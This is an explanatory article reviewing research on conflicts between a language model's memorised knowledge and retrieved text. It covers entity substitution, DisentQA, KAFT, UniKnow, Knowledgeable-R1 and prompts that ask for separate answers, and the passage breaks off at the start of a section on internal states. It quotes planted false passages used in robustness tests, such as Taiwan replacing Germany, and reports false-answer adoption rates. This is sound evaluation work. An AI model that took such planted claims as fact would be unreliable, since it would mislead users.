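# Separate answers and source instructions when a language model's memory contradicts the text it is given

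## What a model remembers, what it is given, and how the two conflict

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a factual question from two sources. One is its memory, which researchers call parametric knowledge. Training leaves facts in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, and the model can state many of these facts when given only the question. The other source is the context, the text that comes with the question, such as a contract that a user pastes in or a news article that a search tool has found. A context-memory conflict occurs when the context supports one answer and memory supports another.

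Much of the context a model receives now comes through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component searches a collection, such as the web or a company's files, for passages relevant to the question. The system puts those passages into the prompt with the question, and the model then answers. The paper that introduced the term, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), showed that replacing the collection with a newer one updates the system's answers as the world changes.

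The simplest example is an office that has changed hands. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that has learned that Barack Obama is the current US president. If someone asks that model in 2018 who the president is, its parametric answer (the one it gives from memory) is Obama. If the prompt also includes that morning's newspaper, the contextual answer (the one the text supports) is Donald Trump. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) lists such updated information as a common cause of conflict. But the text can also be wrong and the model's memory right, as when a search returns an old page or a hoax.

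A model's output does not normally show whether an answer came from memory or from the supplied text, and the two mix even when they agree. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) gave nine models up to 50 true sentences about a topic and asked for an account of it. With the longer contexts, roughly 70% of the sentences in a typical response followed from the supplied text, and Tao and colleagues counted the rest as memory. For instance, GPT-4o restated four supplied facts about the Boeing 717 and added a seating capacity that appeared in none of them.

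### The four cases

A model's memory and its context can each be right or wrong about a question, which gives four cases. The table shows an example of each for a model whose training text ends in 2014, using the question "Who is the US president?"

| Case | Example | Follow the context | Trust memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Asked in 2015, with a 2015 article naming Obama | Right | Right |
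| Only memory right | Asked in 2015, with a 2008 article naming George W. Bush | Wrong | Right |
| Only context right | Asked in 2018, with a 2018 article naming Trump | Right | Wrong |
| Both wrong | Asked in 2022, with the 2018 article | Wrong | Wrong |

Each simple rule fails in exactly one of the two middle rows. A little arithmetic shows what that costs. Let *a* be the share of questions on which both sources are right, *m* the share on which only memory is right, and *c* the share on which only the context is. A model that always follows the context gets *a* + *c* of the questions right. One that always trusts its memory gets *a* + *m*, and a perfect chooser would get *a* + *m* + *c*. So following the context is the better fixed rule whenever *c* is larger than *m*, and its price is *m*, the correct answers that the text overrides. (This assumes that the context always contains some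 answer and that the model obeys the rule perfectly. Real models do not.)

Every remedy has trouble with the bottom row, where memory and context are both wrong. If their errors differ, the disagreement is at least a warning, but comparing them won't reveal an error they share. In that case, declining to answer is the best response available.

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) reports measurements for the same grid. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered 31.7% of one set of single-step questions correctly with no text, and 74.4% with correct passages and an ordinary prompt. On a companion set, it answered 32.3% correctly with no text and 11.3% with wrong passages. Of the questions it could answer from memory, it still answered 28.5% correctly when given wrong passages. Llama 3.1 8B, a similarly small model, still answered 48.5%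 correctly. Without additional training, then, Qwen comes fairly close to always following the context, with the large gain and the large loss that the grid predicts. The paper's remedy is additional training, after which Qwen answered 66.0% correctly where only its memory was right, 73.1% where only the context was right, and 11.9% where both were wrong.

A test that covers only one of the middle rows can therefore make a bad rule look excellent. If every passage is false, for example, a model that ignores all text gets a perfect score for caution. ClashEval, a 2024 benchmark by Wu, Wu and Zou, covers both rows by including cases where wrong text overrides a correct memory and cases where correct text fixes a wrong one.

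### How researchers create conflicts

Researchers usually write the conflict themselves so that they know for certain whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the passage. The older method is entity substitution. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) start with a question, its answer and a passage that contains the answer. Software for recognising names keeps only the cases in which the answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place. The program then replaces every mention of the answer in the passage with something else. For example, if the question is whom the US fought in the First World War, "The United States declared war on Germany" becomes "The United States declared war on Taiwan", and the question stays the same.

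In the standard version, the program replaces the original answer with another of the same type from the same dataset. Other versions use an entity with a chosen level of popularity, an alias of the original answer (which creates no real conflict), or an entity of the wrong type, which produces nonsense. Human graders judged 84% of the passages with standard substitutions to be fluent, compared with 98% of the original passages.

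Longpre and colleagues then sorted each response into original answer, substitute answer or something else. From the first two shares they computed a memorization ratio:

*M* = *p*(original) / (*p*(original) + *p*(substitute))

A ratio of 1 means the model never gave the substitute answer, and a ratio of 0 means it never gave the original. On questions close to its training data, the ratio for Google's T5 language model rose from under 15% in the smallest version to at least 50% in the largest. In 2021, the natural interpretation was that models tend to rely on memory over the text they are given, and that larger models do so more.

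Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the edited passages were part of the reason. They had a model write the opposing passage from scratch, in four steps:

1. Ask the model under test the question with no text, and record its answer together with the background it offers in support.
2. Swap the answer for another of the same type, or flip it if it is true-or-false, and have ChatGPT write a passage that argues for the new answer.
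3. Check with a separate classifier that each passage really supports its answer.
4. Show the model its own background passage, ask again, and throw out the question if the answer changes.

The result is coherent counter-evidence. It can be true, since the model's memory may have been wrong. For example, one model gave the wrong producer for the film *The Cardinal* from memory, and the opposing passage had the right one, Otto Preminger.

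The models of 2023 mostly kept their memorized answers when the contradicting text was made by entity substitution, as the earlier work would predict, but abandoned them when the counter-evidence was coherent. With two coherent passages against the memorized answer and none supporting it, the memorization ratio on questions about named entities was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. The questions were multiple-choice, and the ratio excludes cases in which the model chose "uncertain".

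Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to coherence. In one sentence about the US capital, London replaced Washington D.C., but the sentence still mentioned the USA and the Washington Monument. These details point to the original answer, and ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. A passage written from scratch doesn't contain such conflicting details, and it can also give reasons for its claim. One passage that named Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France cited an official government website and placed the royal palace there. The two kinds of passage therefore differ in both coherence and supporting reasons, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

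Later work supports the main finding. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models of up to 32 billion parameters, replacing a bare false statement ("The capital of Poland is London") with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, or word fragments, elaborating the same claim. The probability of the answer given in the text rose in every model, by a median of 0.19. Length alone does not explain the rise. Unrelated prose of similar length had a comparable effect in one older family of models, but in others it often pushed the answer back towards memory. The experiments also give a reason to distrust any single figure for how far a model follows text, because changing only the wording of the question could move reliance on memory by as much as 95 percentage points.

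### Conflicts between documents

Two retrieved passages can also contradict each other, whatever the model remembers. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) treats this as a separate problem with six types: misinformation, inference, time, granularity, perspective and ambiguity. For example, a passage from 2019 and a conflicting one from 2024 may both have been true when written. An instruction to prefer the context can't settle these conflicts, because both answers are in the context.

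The two problems interact. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 one passage supporting its remembered answer and one contradicting it, the memorization ratio was 65.4%, up from 8.9% with only contradicting passages. One supporting passage was enough to reverse the usual outcome. Results from experiments with one passage may therefore be a poor guide to how a model handles a search tool that returns ten.

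### Finding out what the model knew

Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage, which does not show that the model could have answered without it. A no-context probe tests this by asking the question without any text. In *FutureBench*, a benchmark built on questions about dated news events, Lai and Huang (2026) tell the model to use only its own knowledge and to reply with a fixed phrase if it does not know. Questions that the model answers correctly are known items for that model, and those it answers wrongly or abstains on are unknown items.

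The probe is easy to run but crude, because it rests on one response and counts a lucky guess as knowledge. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) notes that models can often guess some kinds of fact, such as a person's nationality, from the name alone. A model's memory can also be unstable. In the fourth step of Xie and colleagues' procedure, each model read back its own supporting passages, and between 2.3% and 16.6% of its answers about named entities changed, depending on the model. "Known" is best taken to mean that the model gave the right answer once, under one wording.

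After the probe, the researcher adds the passage and asks the question again. One FutureBench question is whom Joe Biden nominated in December 2020 to lead the US health department. The correct answer is Xavier Becerra, and the false passage names Julian Castro. The model can respond in four ways. It can give the correct answer, "Becerra". It can give the planted answer, "Castro", and the share of such responses is the rate of false-answer adoption. It can abstain. Or it can name a third person, which is classed as an other error and is little evidence of the passage's influence. These outcomes should be counted separately because false-answer adoption falls by the same amount whether a prompt turns planted answers into abstentions or into correct answers.

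Probes also show where memory is reliable. *When Not to Trust Language Models* measured how well known a question's subject was by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. The best GPT-3 model of the time correctly answered 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, and larger models improved mainly on popular ones. Retrieved text greatly improved answers about obscure subjects but sometimes worsened answers about famous ones, where memory was already good and the passage could mislead. Those models are long out of date, and the level of popularity at which memory becomes reliable may have changed. In the two largest Qwen3 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, the frequency of a country's name no longer predicted whether memory would win a conflict.

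The date when training data ends is a firmer limit on what a model remembers. On events from January 2020 to April 2024, before its training data ended, GPT-5.1 answered about 78% of Lai and Huang's questions without being given any text, and DeepSeek-V3 answered 41%. On events from November 2024 to April 2026, the figures were 4.6% and 1.3%. Every model has such a date, though newer models have later ones.

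### Faithful or correct

A response is faithful if it agrees with the supplied text and correct if it agrees with the facts. A faithful response is therefore also correct when the text is true, but incorrect when the text is false. In the altered First World War passage, "Taiwan" is faithful but incorrect. Longpre and colleagues count it as the response a model should ideally give. Lai and Huang would count it as false-answer adoption, because they judge correctness by the facts even when the prompt tells the model to put the passage first.

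Shaier and colleagues make a serious case for faithfulness. They hold that relevant context should always take priority over memory, because the world keeps changing and a system has to change with it. This is plainly right for the president in 2018, but much less convincing when the text comes from a stranger's web page or from someone who wants to mislead the model.

The right answer also depends on what the user is asking. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives the example of a document that names David Nutter as director of the film *Supercock*, while the model has learned that it was Gus Trikonis. The right answer is Nutter if the question begins "Based on this document" and Trikonis if it begins "Based on your own knowledge". Similarly, someone checking a contract for errors needs to know what the contract says, including its errors. Most everyday questions don't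 name a source, and the person asking wants the truth. Answers to those questions should be judged on correctness, and a model that becomes more faithful to the document may answer them less accurately.

The two families of remedies are disentangled answering and source-aware prompting. In disentangled answering, the model gives its parametric answer and its contextual answer separately, either because it was trained to, as in the 2022 method DisentQA, or because the prompt asks it to. In source-aware prompting, the model gives a single answer, and the prompt tells it which source to prefer or where the text comes from.

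## Training a model to give two answers

One way to separate a model's memory from its context is to train it to report an answer from each. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) did this by fine-tuning Google's T5 language model, which means training it further on examples of one task. The fine-tuned model gave two labelled answers to every question, first from the context and then from memory, as in "contextual: Brazil, parametric: Ukraine". A product could use such a reply to tell the user that the document gives one answer and the model's own knowledge another.

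T5 is a small model by today's standards, and its 2022 scores are a poor guide to how well current models would do. The experiment is still useful because its comparisons are unusually thorough and show that a model can learn to label an answer "parametric" without having got it from memory. This problem may affect any model trained this way.

### Four kinds of training example

The training data came from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. Each search comes with a passage and a short answer that the passage supports. One question is "What country shares borders with both Belarus and Romania?", and its passage lists Ukraine's seven neighbours. Neeman and colleagues turned this item into four training examples by changing only the passage.

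| Kind of example | Passage | Contextual target | Parametric target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | The original, about Ukraine | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| Counterfactual | The same, with "Brazil" in place of "Ukraine" | Brazil | Ukraine |
| Empty | None | Unanswerable | Ukraine |
| Random | An unrelated text about the Hindu epic of Rama | Unanswerable | Ukraine |

The counterfactual passages come from entity substitution, and these are the only examples whose targets name two different countries. The model learns from the empty and random passages to abstain in the contextual slot when the text contains no answer, while still answering in the parametric slot.

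The parametric target is always the answer from the dataset. Neeman and colleagues assume that T5 had already learned at least some of these facts. When T5 had not learned a fact, the example trains it to produce an answer it could not have recalled. The second slot is therefore trained to hold the correct answer regardless of the passage, which may differ from what the model had memorized.

The training set had 85,540 examples with original passages, the same number with empty passages and the same number with random ones. It had only 30,653 with altered passages, because entity substitution works only when the answer is a named entity. The test used the same 1,365 questions in all four conditions. The main model had 11 billion parameters, and a smaller one had 770 million. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference wording, so "Napoleon" was marked wrong if the reference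 was "Napoleon Bonaparte".

### Where the robustness came from

After ordinary fine-tuning, with original passages and one answer per question, T5 gave the answer in the altered passage 66.81% of the time. The model trained to give two answers, using all four kinds of example, gave a contextual answer that matched the altered passage 84.91% of the time. Neeman and colleagues also trained single-answer models on the same data, so the effect of the second answer can be separated from the effect of the data. The table shows how often each model's contextual answer matched the altered passage.

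| Passages in the training data | One answer | Two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.81% | – |
| Original, empty and random | 69.30% | 64.62% |
| Original and altered | 79.63% | 76.92% |
| All four kinds | 84.98% | 84.91% |

With all four kinds of data, the single-answer model scored 84.98%, getting one more of the 1,365 questions right than the two-answer model. The robustness therefore came from the data. The second answer gave the user more information but did not make the first answer more faithful to the text, and with less varied data the two-answer models did slightly worse than the single-answer ones.

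Training on altered passages also taught the model to separate its two answers. A two-answer model trained without them gave the same answer twice for 99.71% of the altered test passages. It also wrote "unanswerable" for only 35.60% of the random passages, although its training had included many of them. When asked who won the women's Royal Rumble wrestling match in 2018 and given an unrelated passage, it answered "Naomi" twice, but the winner was Asuka. After training on all four kinds of passage, the model wrote "unanswerable" for 99.49% of the random passages, and its two answers matched for only 18.46% of the altered ones. The smaller T5 separated its answers less well, and they matched for 33.99% of the altered passages.

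On original passages, the two-answer model's contextual accuracy was slightly lower, at 78.10% compared with 79.34% after ordinary fine-tuning. Neeman and colleagues inspected the 73 questions on which the ordinary model was marked correct and the two-answer model was marked wrong. In 14 of them, the two-answer model's answer was correct but worded differently from the reference, and in 8 the model had wrongly declared the question unanswerable.

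The 84.91% figure doesn't show how often the model put text above a contrary memory, for two reasons. First, the model probably had no such memory for most of the test questions, since a T5 model fine-tuned to answer without any passage got only 27.69% of them right. Second, the model may have learned to recognise the edits. It was more accurate on altered passages than on original ones, and Neeman and colleagues suggest that this is because the edited text reads somewhat unnaturally, a flaw that a well-written hoax wouldn't have.

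### Whether the second answer comes from memory

The accuracy of the parametric answer varied widely across the four conditions. If the answer came only from memory, it would be the same whatever passage the model was given, and so would its accuracy.

| Passage | Parametric answer correct, all questions | Correct, answers absent from training data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.87% | 68.05% |
| Altered | 44.69% | 12.72% |
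| Random | 30.18% | 7.10% |
| Empty | 31.14% | 7.40% |

The model answered 31.14% of the questions correctly without a passage, which is a fair estimate of what it could recall unaided, and 74.87% with the original passage. The extra 44 points came from the passage. Training rewarded the model for using the passage this way, because the two targets are identical in every factual example, so copying the contextual answer into the second slot is never wrong there.

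Agreement between the two answers is therefore weak evidence that either is right. The answers matched 93.55% of the time on original passages, although the model could answer fewer than a third of these questions without the passage. A user who saw the same answer twice would think the model's memory had confirmed the document, when usually the model had only repeated the document's answer.

With altered passages, the parametric answer was right more often than with no passage at all (44.69% against 31.14%), even though the passage contained a wrong answer. Neeman and colleagues think the model may be using hints in the passage. The passage about "Brazil" still lists Ukraine's neighbours, much as the altered sentence about London still mentioned the Washington Monument, so the parametric answer may draw on the passage as well as on memory.

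Together, these numbers fit a model that copies from the passage when it looks normal and answers from memory when it looks edited. The experiment does not establish that T5 worked this way. If it did, a fluent false passage like those Xie and colleagues generated would probably lead it to give the same false answer in both slots, and the user would get no warning when one is most useful.

The right-hand column of the table deals with another possibility, that the model had picked up its answers during fine-tuning. It covers only the test questions whose answers never appeared as answers in the training set. On these, parametric accuracy with an empty passage fell from 31.14% to 7.40%. The model fine-tuned to answer without passages fell too, from 27.69% to 9.76%, so the two-answer model's small lead over it disappeared. (The percentages imply 338 such questions, so the two models differ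 by only eight correct answers.)

Part of this fall may occur because answers that recur in a set of Google searches tend to be famous people and places, which a model is more likely to have learned about in its original training. But with altered passages, only 18% of the two-answer model's parametric answers were ones it had not seen as answers during fine-tuning, which is further evidence of repetition. Neeman and colleagues conclude that the model draws on its original training but tends strongly to repeat answers from fine-tuning.

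### Leakage in both directions

In some cases, the model's two answers contaminated each other, but it kept them separate when asked about the first moon landing. The altered passage named the actor Freddie Highmore as the first man on the moon, and the model gave Highmore as its contextual answer and Neil Armstrong as its parametric one.

The model failed to separate the two answers for a passage on psychoanalysis in which Robert Remak had replaced Sigmund Freud. It named Remak in both, so the context had influenced the parametric answer. For a table in which Ben Savage had replaced Johnny Depp as a star of *Pirates of the Caribbean*, the model answered "Johnny Depp" twice. Here the contextual answer came from memory, and the user would wrongly believe that the table named Depp.

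Leakage can also change the parametric answer without making it match the text. One example is the question of who "the guy" on *Keeping Up with the Kardashians* is. With the original passage, about Jonathan Cheban, the parametric answer was Scott Disick. When the actor Jason Momoa's name replaced Cheban's in the passage, it became Kanye West. Disick and West are both prominent men on the show, so either answer could plausibly come from memory, and the passage's effect is visible only when the two runs are compared.

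Leakage of context into the parametric answer is the more serious of the two kinds for anyone who wants a second opinion on a document, because a reader can check a contextual answer against the text but has nothing to check a parametric answer against. The safest way to get a parametric answer is a no-context probe, which asks the question without any passage that could influence the answer.

Neeman and colleagues list further limits. They always supplied a passage that annotators had judged to answer the question, whereas a search tool often returns something less useful. Their random passages were off-topic and so easy to dismiss. A passage on the right subject that lacks the answer would be a harder test. They also trained each model only once because of the cost.

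### One answer with a source label

At about the same time, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, trained models to give one answer and its source. Their method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), trains models to prioritize relevant context over memory, and memory over irrelevant context. Context counts as relevant only if it logically implies an answer to the question, not merely if it is on the same topic.

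Let *M* be the original model, *M′* the fine-tuned one, *q* the question and *c* the context. The training targets are:

*M′*(*c* + *q*) = the answer in the context, if *c* is relevant

*M′*(*c* + *q*) = *M*(*q*), if *c* is irrelevant or empty

In the second line, *M*(*q*) is the answer, right or wrong, that the model gave before fine-tuning when asked the question without any context. If the model declined to answer, the target was "unsure". KAFT therefore trains the model to report what it had learned, whereas DisentQA trains it to produce the correct answer. The disadvantage of KAFT's method is that every model needs its own training set.

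In one example, the question is which rock group Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters were in, and the altered passage replaces Pink Floyd with The Rolling Stones. The KAFT model answered "The Rolling Stones (from context)". The label is accurate, but the user does not learn that the model's memory held a different answer. DisentQA's format would have let the model give both answers.

Li and colleagues used a more demanding test of conflict, with only questions that all five of their original models could answer without any text, so every altered passage contradicted something the model had learned. The largest model, Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters, gave the altered answer 24 times as often after KAFT as after standard fine-tuning. The ratio is so large partly because the standard version almost never gave that answer (at most about 4% of the time, since the KAFT version's rate can't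 exceed 100%). KAFT also made PaLM 1.6 times as good as the original model at not taking answers from irrelevant passages.

The same experiments help explain why fine-tuned models of that period ignored text so often. Standard question-answering data contain many passages that do not support the answer given with them, and a model trained on such pairs learns to answer without using the passage. As Li and colleagues cleaned up the data, the share of altered passages that the 62-billion-parameter PaLM followed rose from 15% to 52%, even though its training data contained no altered passages.

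Fine-tuning on false passages did little to teach the models the false answers. When Li and colleagues repeated the no-context probe after fine-tuning, the largest PaLM's answers matched the planted ones 0.7% of the time, compared with 0.6% before. The biggest rise in any model was from 6.1% to 7.2%, in the smaller T5.

### Training a model to abstain when neither source has the answer

Most later work still has the model give a single answer and tries to improve how it chooses that answer. *UniKnow* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sorts questions by which source contains an answer: both the context and the model's memory, only the context, only memory, or neither. The model should follow the context in the first two cases, use its memory in the third and reply "unknown" in the fourth.

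Kim and colleagues tested what a model remembered by asking it each question ten times without giving it any text. They classed a question as known if at least seven answers were correct and unknown if none was, and excluded the rest. This is stricter than asking once, and it also screens out facts on which a model's memory is divided. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls this division intra-memory conflict and attributes it to contradictory versions of a fact in the training data.

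The training set had only 1,000 questions, half known and half unknown, each paired with four passages: the original, one with a substituted answer, a random one, and a search result that looked relevant but lacked the answer. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B, a small open model, gave the required response, averaged over seven datasets.

| Source with an answer | Required response | No extra training | KAFT | UniKnow training |
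|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, in conflict | Contextual answer | 59.1% | 85.6% | 87.8% |
| Context only | Contextual answer | 66.2% | 76.6% | 77.4% |
| Memory only | Parametric answer | 85.2% | 87.9% | 67.1% |
| Neither | Abstain | 6.7% | 12.5% | 74.6% |

The gain in the last row is large, but in the third row, where the passage was useless and the model could answer from memory, the share of correct answers fell by 18 points. False abstention was a common error here because the model had learned to answer "unknown" too readily. The change in this row depends heavily on the model. Mistral 7B fell from 83.7% to 53.0%, while the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 rose from 53.8% to 72.3%.

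The comparison with KAFT is not entirely fair, because Kim and colleagues replaced KAFT's original targets with the datasets' correct answers. This removed the "unsure" targets that Li and colleagues had used, which may be one reason why Kim and colleagues' version so rarely abstained.

A more basic limitation is that UniKnow assumes the context is true. One question is which film had "Do You Know Where You're Going To?" as its theme. The correct answer is *Mahogany*, but the altered passage gives *Topaz*, and the model gets credit only for *Topaz*. The 87.8% in the first row therefore measures faithfulness to the context, which is also the rate at which the model adopts false answers.

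### Rewarding a correct memory

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* makes the opposite assumption, that the context may be false and the model should sometimes overrule it. Its method, Knowledgeable-R1, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and training makes the better ones more likely. The usual version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with others written for the same prompt. If *R* is the reward for an answer, which depends on whether it is correct, then its advantage is:

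*A* = (*R* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. This can fail when a passage is persuasive but wrong. If the model writes four answers after reading the passage and all four repeat the error, every reward is 0, so no answer is better than the average and the model learns nothing.

Knowledgeable-R1 adds answers from memory to the comparison, in three steps:

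1. The model answers the question several times without the passage, and training rewards the correct answers.
2. It answers several times with the passage, and training again rewards the correct answers.
3. The method takes the answers from the first step, treats them as possible replies to the prompt with the passage, and compares them with the answers from the second step in one pool.

Suppose that three of four answers from memory are correct and that all four answers written with the passage are wrong. The mean reward of the pool is 3/8, so each correct memory answer has an advantage of about +1.3 and each wrong contextual answer has an advantage of about −0.8. These advantages train the model to keep its own answer even when the passage is misleading. The method also reduces the penalty for wrong memory answers, so that a run of good passages does not train the model to stop keeping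 its own answers.

On a set of multi-step questions with wrong passages, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 13.5% correctly before training, 26.9% after GRPO and 43.9% after Knowledgeable-R1. On questions the untrained model could answer without text, the figures were 32.5%, 57.6% and 89.6%. With correct passages, Knowledgeable-R1 scored 75.1%, slightly below GRPO's 77.6%.

Better resistance to bad text explains at most part of the gain. The trained model also improved with no passage, from 25.9% to 36.7% on the same questions. It did better still with a wrong passage (43.9%), whereas a model that ignored wrong passages would do equally well in both cases. As with DisentQA, the false passages may contain hints. The training and test questions also came from the same collection of artificial conflicts, so the model may have learned something about how those passages were made.

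Knowledgeable-R1 scored 17.0 points higher than GRPO when passages were wrong and 2.5 points lower when they were correct. If the two question sets are comparable, it scores higher overall once more than about 13% of passages are wrong. A company searching its own well-kept manuals might be below that level, while a system reading the open web might be above it.

These results come from training in which half the passages were wrong. When only 1% were wrong, the trained model correctly answered 17.3% of the questions that came with wrong passages, compared with 14.3% for GRPO. Its lead shrank from 17 points to 3, so most of the benefit depended on showing the model many false passages. The paper still takes the remaining lead as proof that the model learns a rule for when to distrust text, not just the error rate of its training data.

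## Prompting a model for two separate answers

A user who can't retrain a model can still ask it for both answers in the prompt. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They set three goals for a model whose memory conflicts with its context:

1. Notice that a conflict exists.
2. Locate it, which includes recognising whether it affects the user's question.
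3. Give distinct answers, one from the context and one from memory.

Wang and colleagues want two answers because the better source depends on the situation. The model should usually rely on the text when it contains an update, and should rely on memory when someone may have tampered with the text. When the two differ on a matter of opinion, there may be no single right answer. They would therefore have the model return both answers and let the user choose. This helps a user who knows where the text came from, such as a lawyer who knows which draft of a contract the parties signed, more than one who can't tell which answer to believe.

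The test covered 9,083 topics in 20 fields, from mathematics to music. GPT-3.5 wrote about 50 words on each topic from memory, and a program then made each description false by entity substitution. In about two-thirds of cases, the program replaced the topic itself. For example, it replaced "Pareto optimality" with "trade balance" in a description of the economic state in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. When asked to name this state, the model should give "trade balance" as its contextual answer and "Pareto efficiency", another name for Pareto optimality, as its parametric answer.

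A parametric answer counted as correct if it matched the one GPT-3.5 gave when prompted with only the question. The test therefore measures whether a model can still report its memory when the prompt includes a contradicting passage, not whether that memory is true.

### How the wording changed the results

When asked simply to "Answer the question based on the given context and your own knowledge respectively," GPT-3.5 usually gave only one answer, and it got both answers right in 3.1% of cases. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised this to 28.5%. The examples gave each pair of answers without explanation, such as "acetone; acetamide" for a question about a chemical.

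For step-by-step reasoning, Wang and colleagues rewrote the examples so that each answer stated its source, as in "Based on the given context, the answer is acetone". That raised the score to 47.3%. Such examples contain little reasoning, so the gain probably came from labelling the answers with their sources.

In a single call to the model, the tailored prompt asks for one answer "solely based on the given context" and another "solely based on your own knowledge". An instruction to disregard the context and a repeat of the question appear between the two answers, because models of the time tended to lose track of material far back in a long prompt. The worked examples contain the extra instruction, and GPT-3.5 copies it before giving its second answer.

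| Prompt | Parametric answer right | Contextual answer right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 40.0% | 35.0% | 3.1% |
| Plain request with examples | 37.2% | 76.5% | 28.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 57.5% | 78.2% | 47.3% |
| Notes from memory added first | 64.3% | 81.4% | 55.1% |
| Tailored prompt | 65.8% | 81.5% | 56.9% |

The special words had less effect than the last row suggests. When Wang and colleagues varied only the instruction above the bare-pair examples, most of the gain came from clearly asking for two responses. The original wording scored 27.8%, a request to "produce two responses" scored 42.0%, and adding "solely" raised that to 45.5%.

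These scores are out of date. GPT-4 already scored 60.4% with worked examples and 65.6% with notes from memory, up from 5.7% with the plain request, though Wang and colleagues did not try the tailored prompt on it. Much of the early failure came from misunderstanding the format, and a current model will very probably return two answers when a prompt asks for them.

The parametric column shows that even with the tailored prompt, GPT-3.5 failed to repeat its own no-context answer in 34% of cases. Unstable memory is unlikely to explain all of these failures. When Wang and colleagues asked 600 questions again without the passage, at a setting that makes output more random, about 90% of the new answers matched the original or meant the same thing. Most of these matching answers used different words, so strict marking may account for some of the failures. The rest look like the leakage seen in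 DisentQA.

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *Task Matters* (2025), in which Sun, Bai and Dredze gave models text that contradicted their memory, in tasks that called for different sources. The conflicting text lowered accuracy even when a task required only memory, and plausible text lowered it more than implausible text. An instruction to answer "solely" from memory is therefore likely to work least well when the text is false but plausible.

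### Noticing and locating the conflict

Wang and colleagues tested the other two goals with yes-or-no questions. When asked directly whether a passage conflicted with its memory, GPT-3.5 detected only 14.4% of the conflicts, though it almost never raised a false alarm. With a tailored prompt that had it check the passage sentence by sentence, it detected 72.8% but raised more false alarms.

Locating a conflict was harder. The model had to say "yes" only if the passage was false and the question was about the false part. The tailored prompt had the model answer from memory, find the relevant sentences in the passage, extract an answer from them and compare the two answers. This prompt's F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of conflicts found, was 0.535. A simpler method called self-ask, in which the model asks and answers its own follow-up questions,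 scored 0.621. Neither score is impressive, since a model that always said "yes" would score 0.4 if the four combinations of passage and question were equally common.

GPT-3.5 failed in two ways on the Pareto example. With step-by-step reasoning, it gave "trade balance" as the answer from both sources and so found no conflict. With self-ask, it correctly gave "trade balance" and "Pareto efficiency", but then said that the two did not contradict each other. Having a separate program compare the answers easily avoids the self-ask failure, but it can't correct an answer that the passage has already influenced.

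### One call or two, and which answer first

Each word a model writes can depend on all the text before it, so a passage in the prompt can influence both answers, and the model may fail to follow an instruction to disregard it. Asking for the parametric answer first does not solve this in a single call, because the model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. The passage cannot influence the parametric answer if the model gives that answer before seeing the passage.

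| Design | Seen before the parametric answer | Seen before the contextual answer |
|---|---|---|
| One call, context first | Question, passage, contextual answer | Question, passage |
| One call, memory first | Question, passage | Question, passage, parametric answer |
| One conversation, passage sent after the parametric answer | Question | Question, passage, parametric answer |
| Two separate calls | Question | Question, passage |

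Only the last two designs keep the passage out of the context when the model generates its parametric answer, and only two separate calls also keep each answer out of the context for the other. The call without the passage is the no-context probe.

The passage may do harm even when it is irrelevant to the question. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* that models suppress what they know whenever there is any context, relevant or not. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* gives the example of a model that can name the director of *The Dark Knight*, but not when a passage about medieval poetry comes before the question. It also reports, from the same line of work, that six models disregarded their learned answer in over 60% of such cases.

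That figure evidently depends on the model, the task and the prompt. In the UniKnow experiments, Llama 3 8B still correctly answered most questions whose answers it had memorized when the passage was useless. A separate call removes the problem whatever the size of the effect.

Wang and colleagues never varied the order alone, so there is little direct evidence on whether to ask for the memory answer or the context answer first. Their tailored prompt for two answers puts the context first, and their prompt for locating conflicts puts memory first. Self-ask, which asks about the context first, beat the memory-first prompt, but the two differ in other ways. The closest thing to a test is the prompt with notes from memory, in which the model wrote down what it knew in a separate call containing only the question, and the researchers then added these notes to the step-by-step prompt. Parametric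 accuracy rose from 57.5% to 64.3%. The argument for two calls is therefore based mainly on how the models work.

### Whether the model holds both answers when it gives one

Asking for two answers makes sense only if the model can still retrieve the answer it would otherwise leave out. Researchers have looked for that answer in the internal states of open models, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt.

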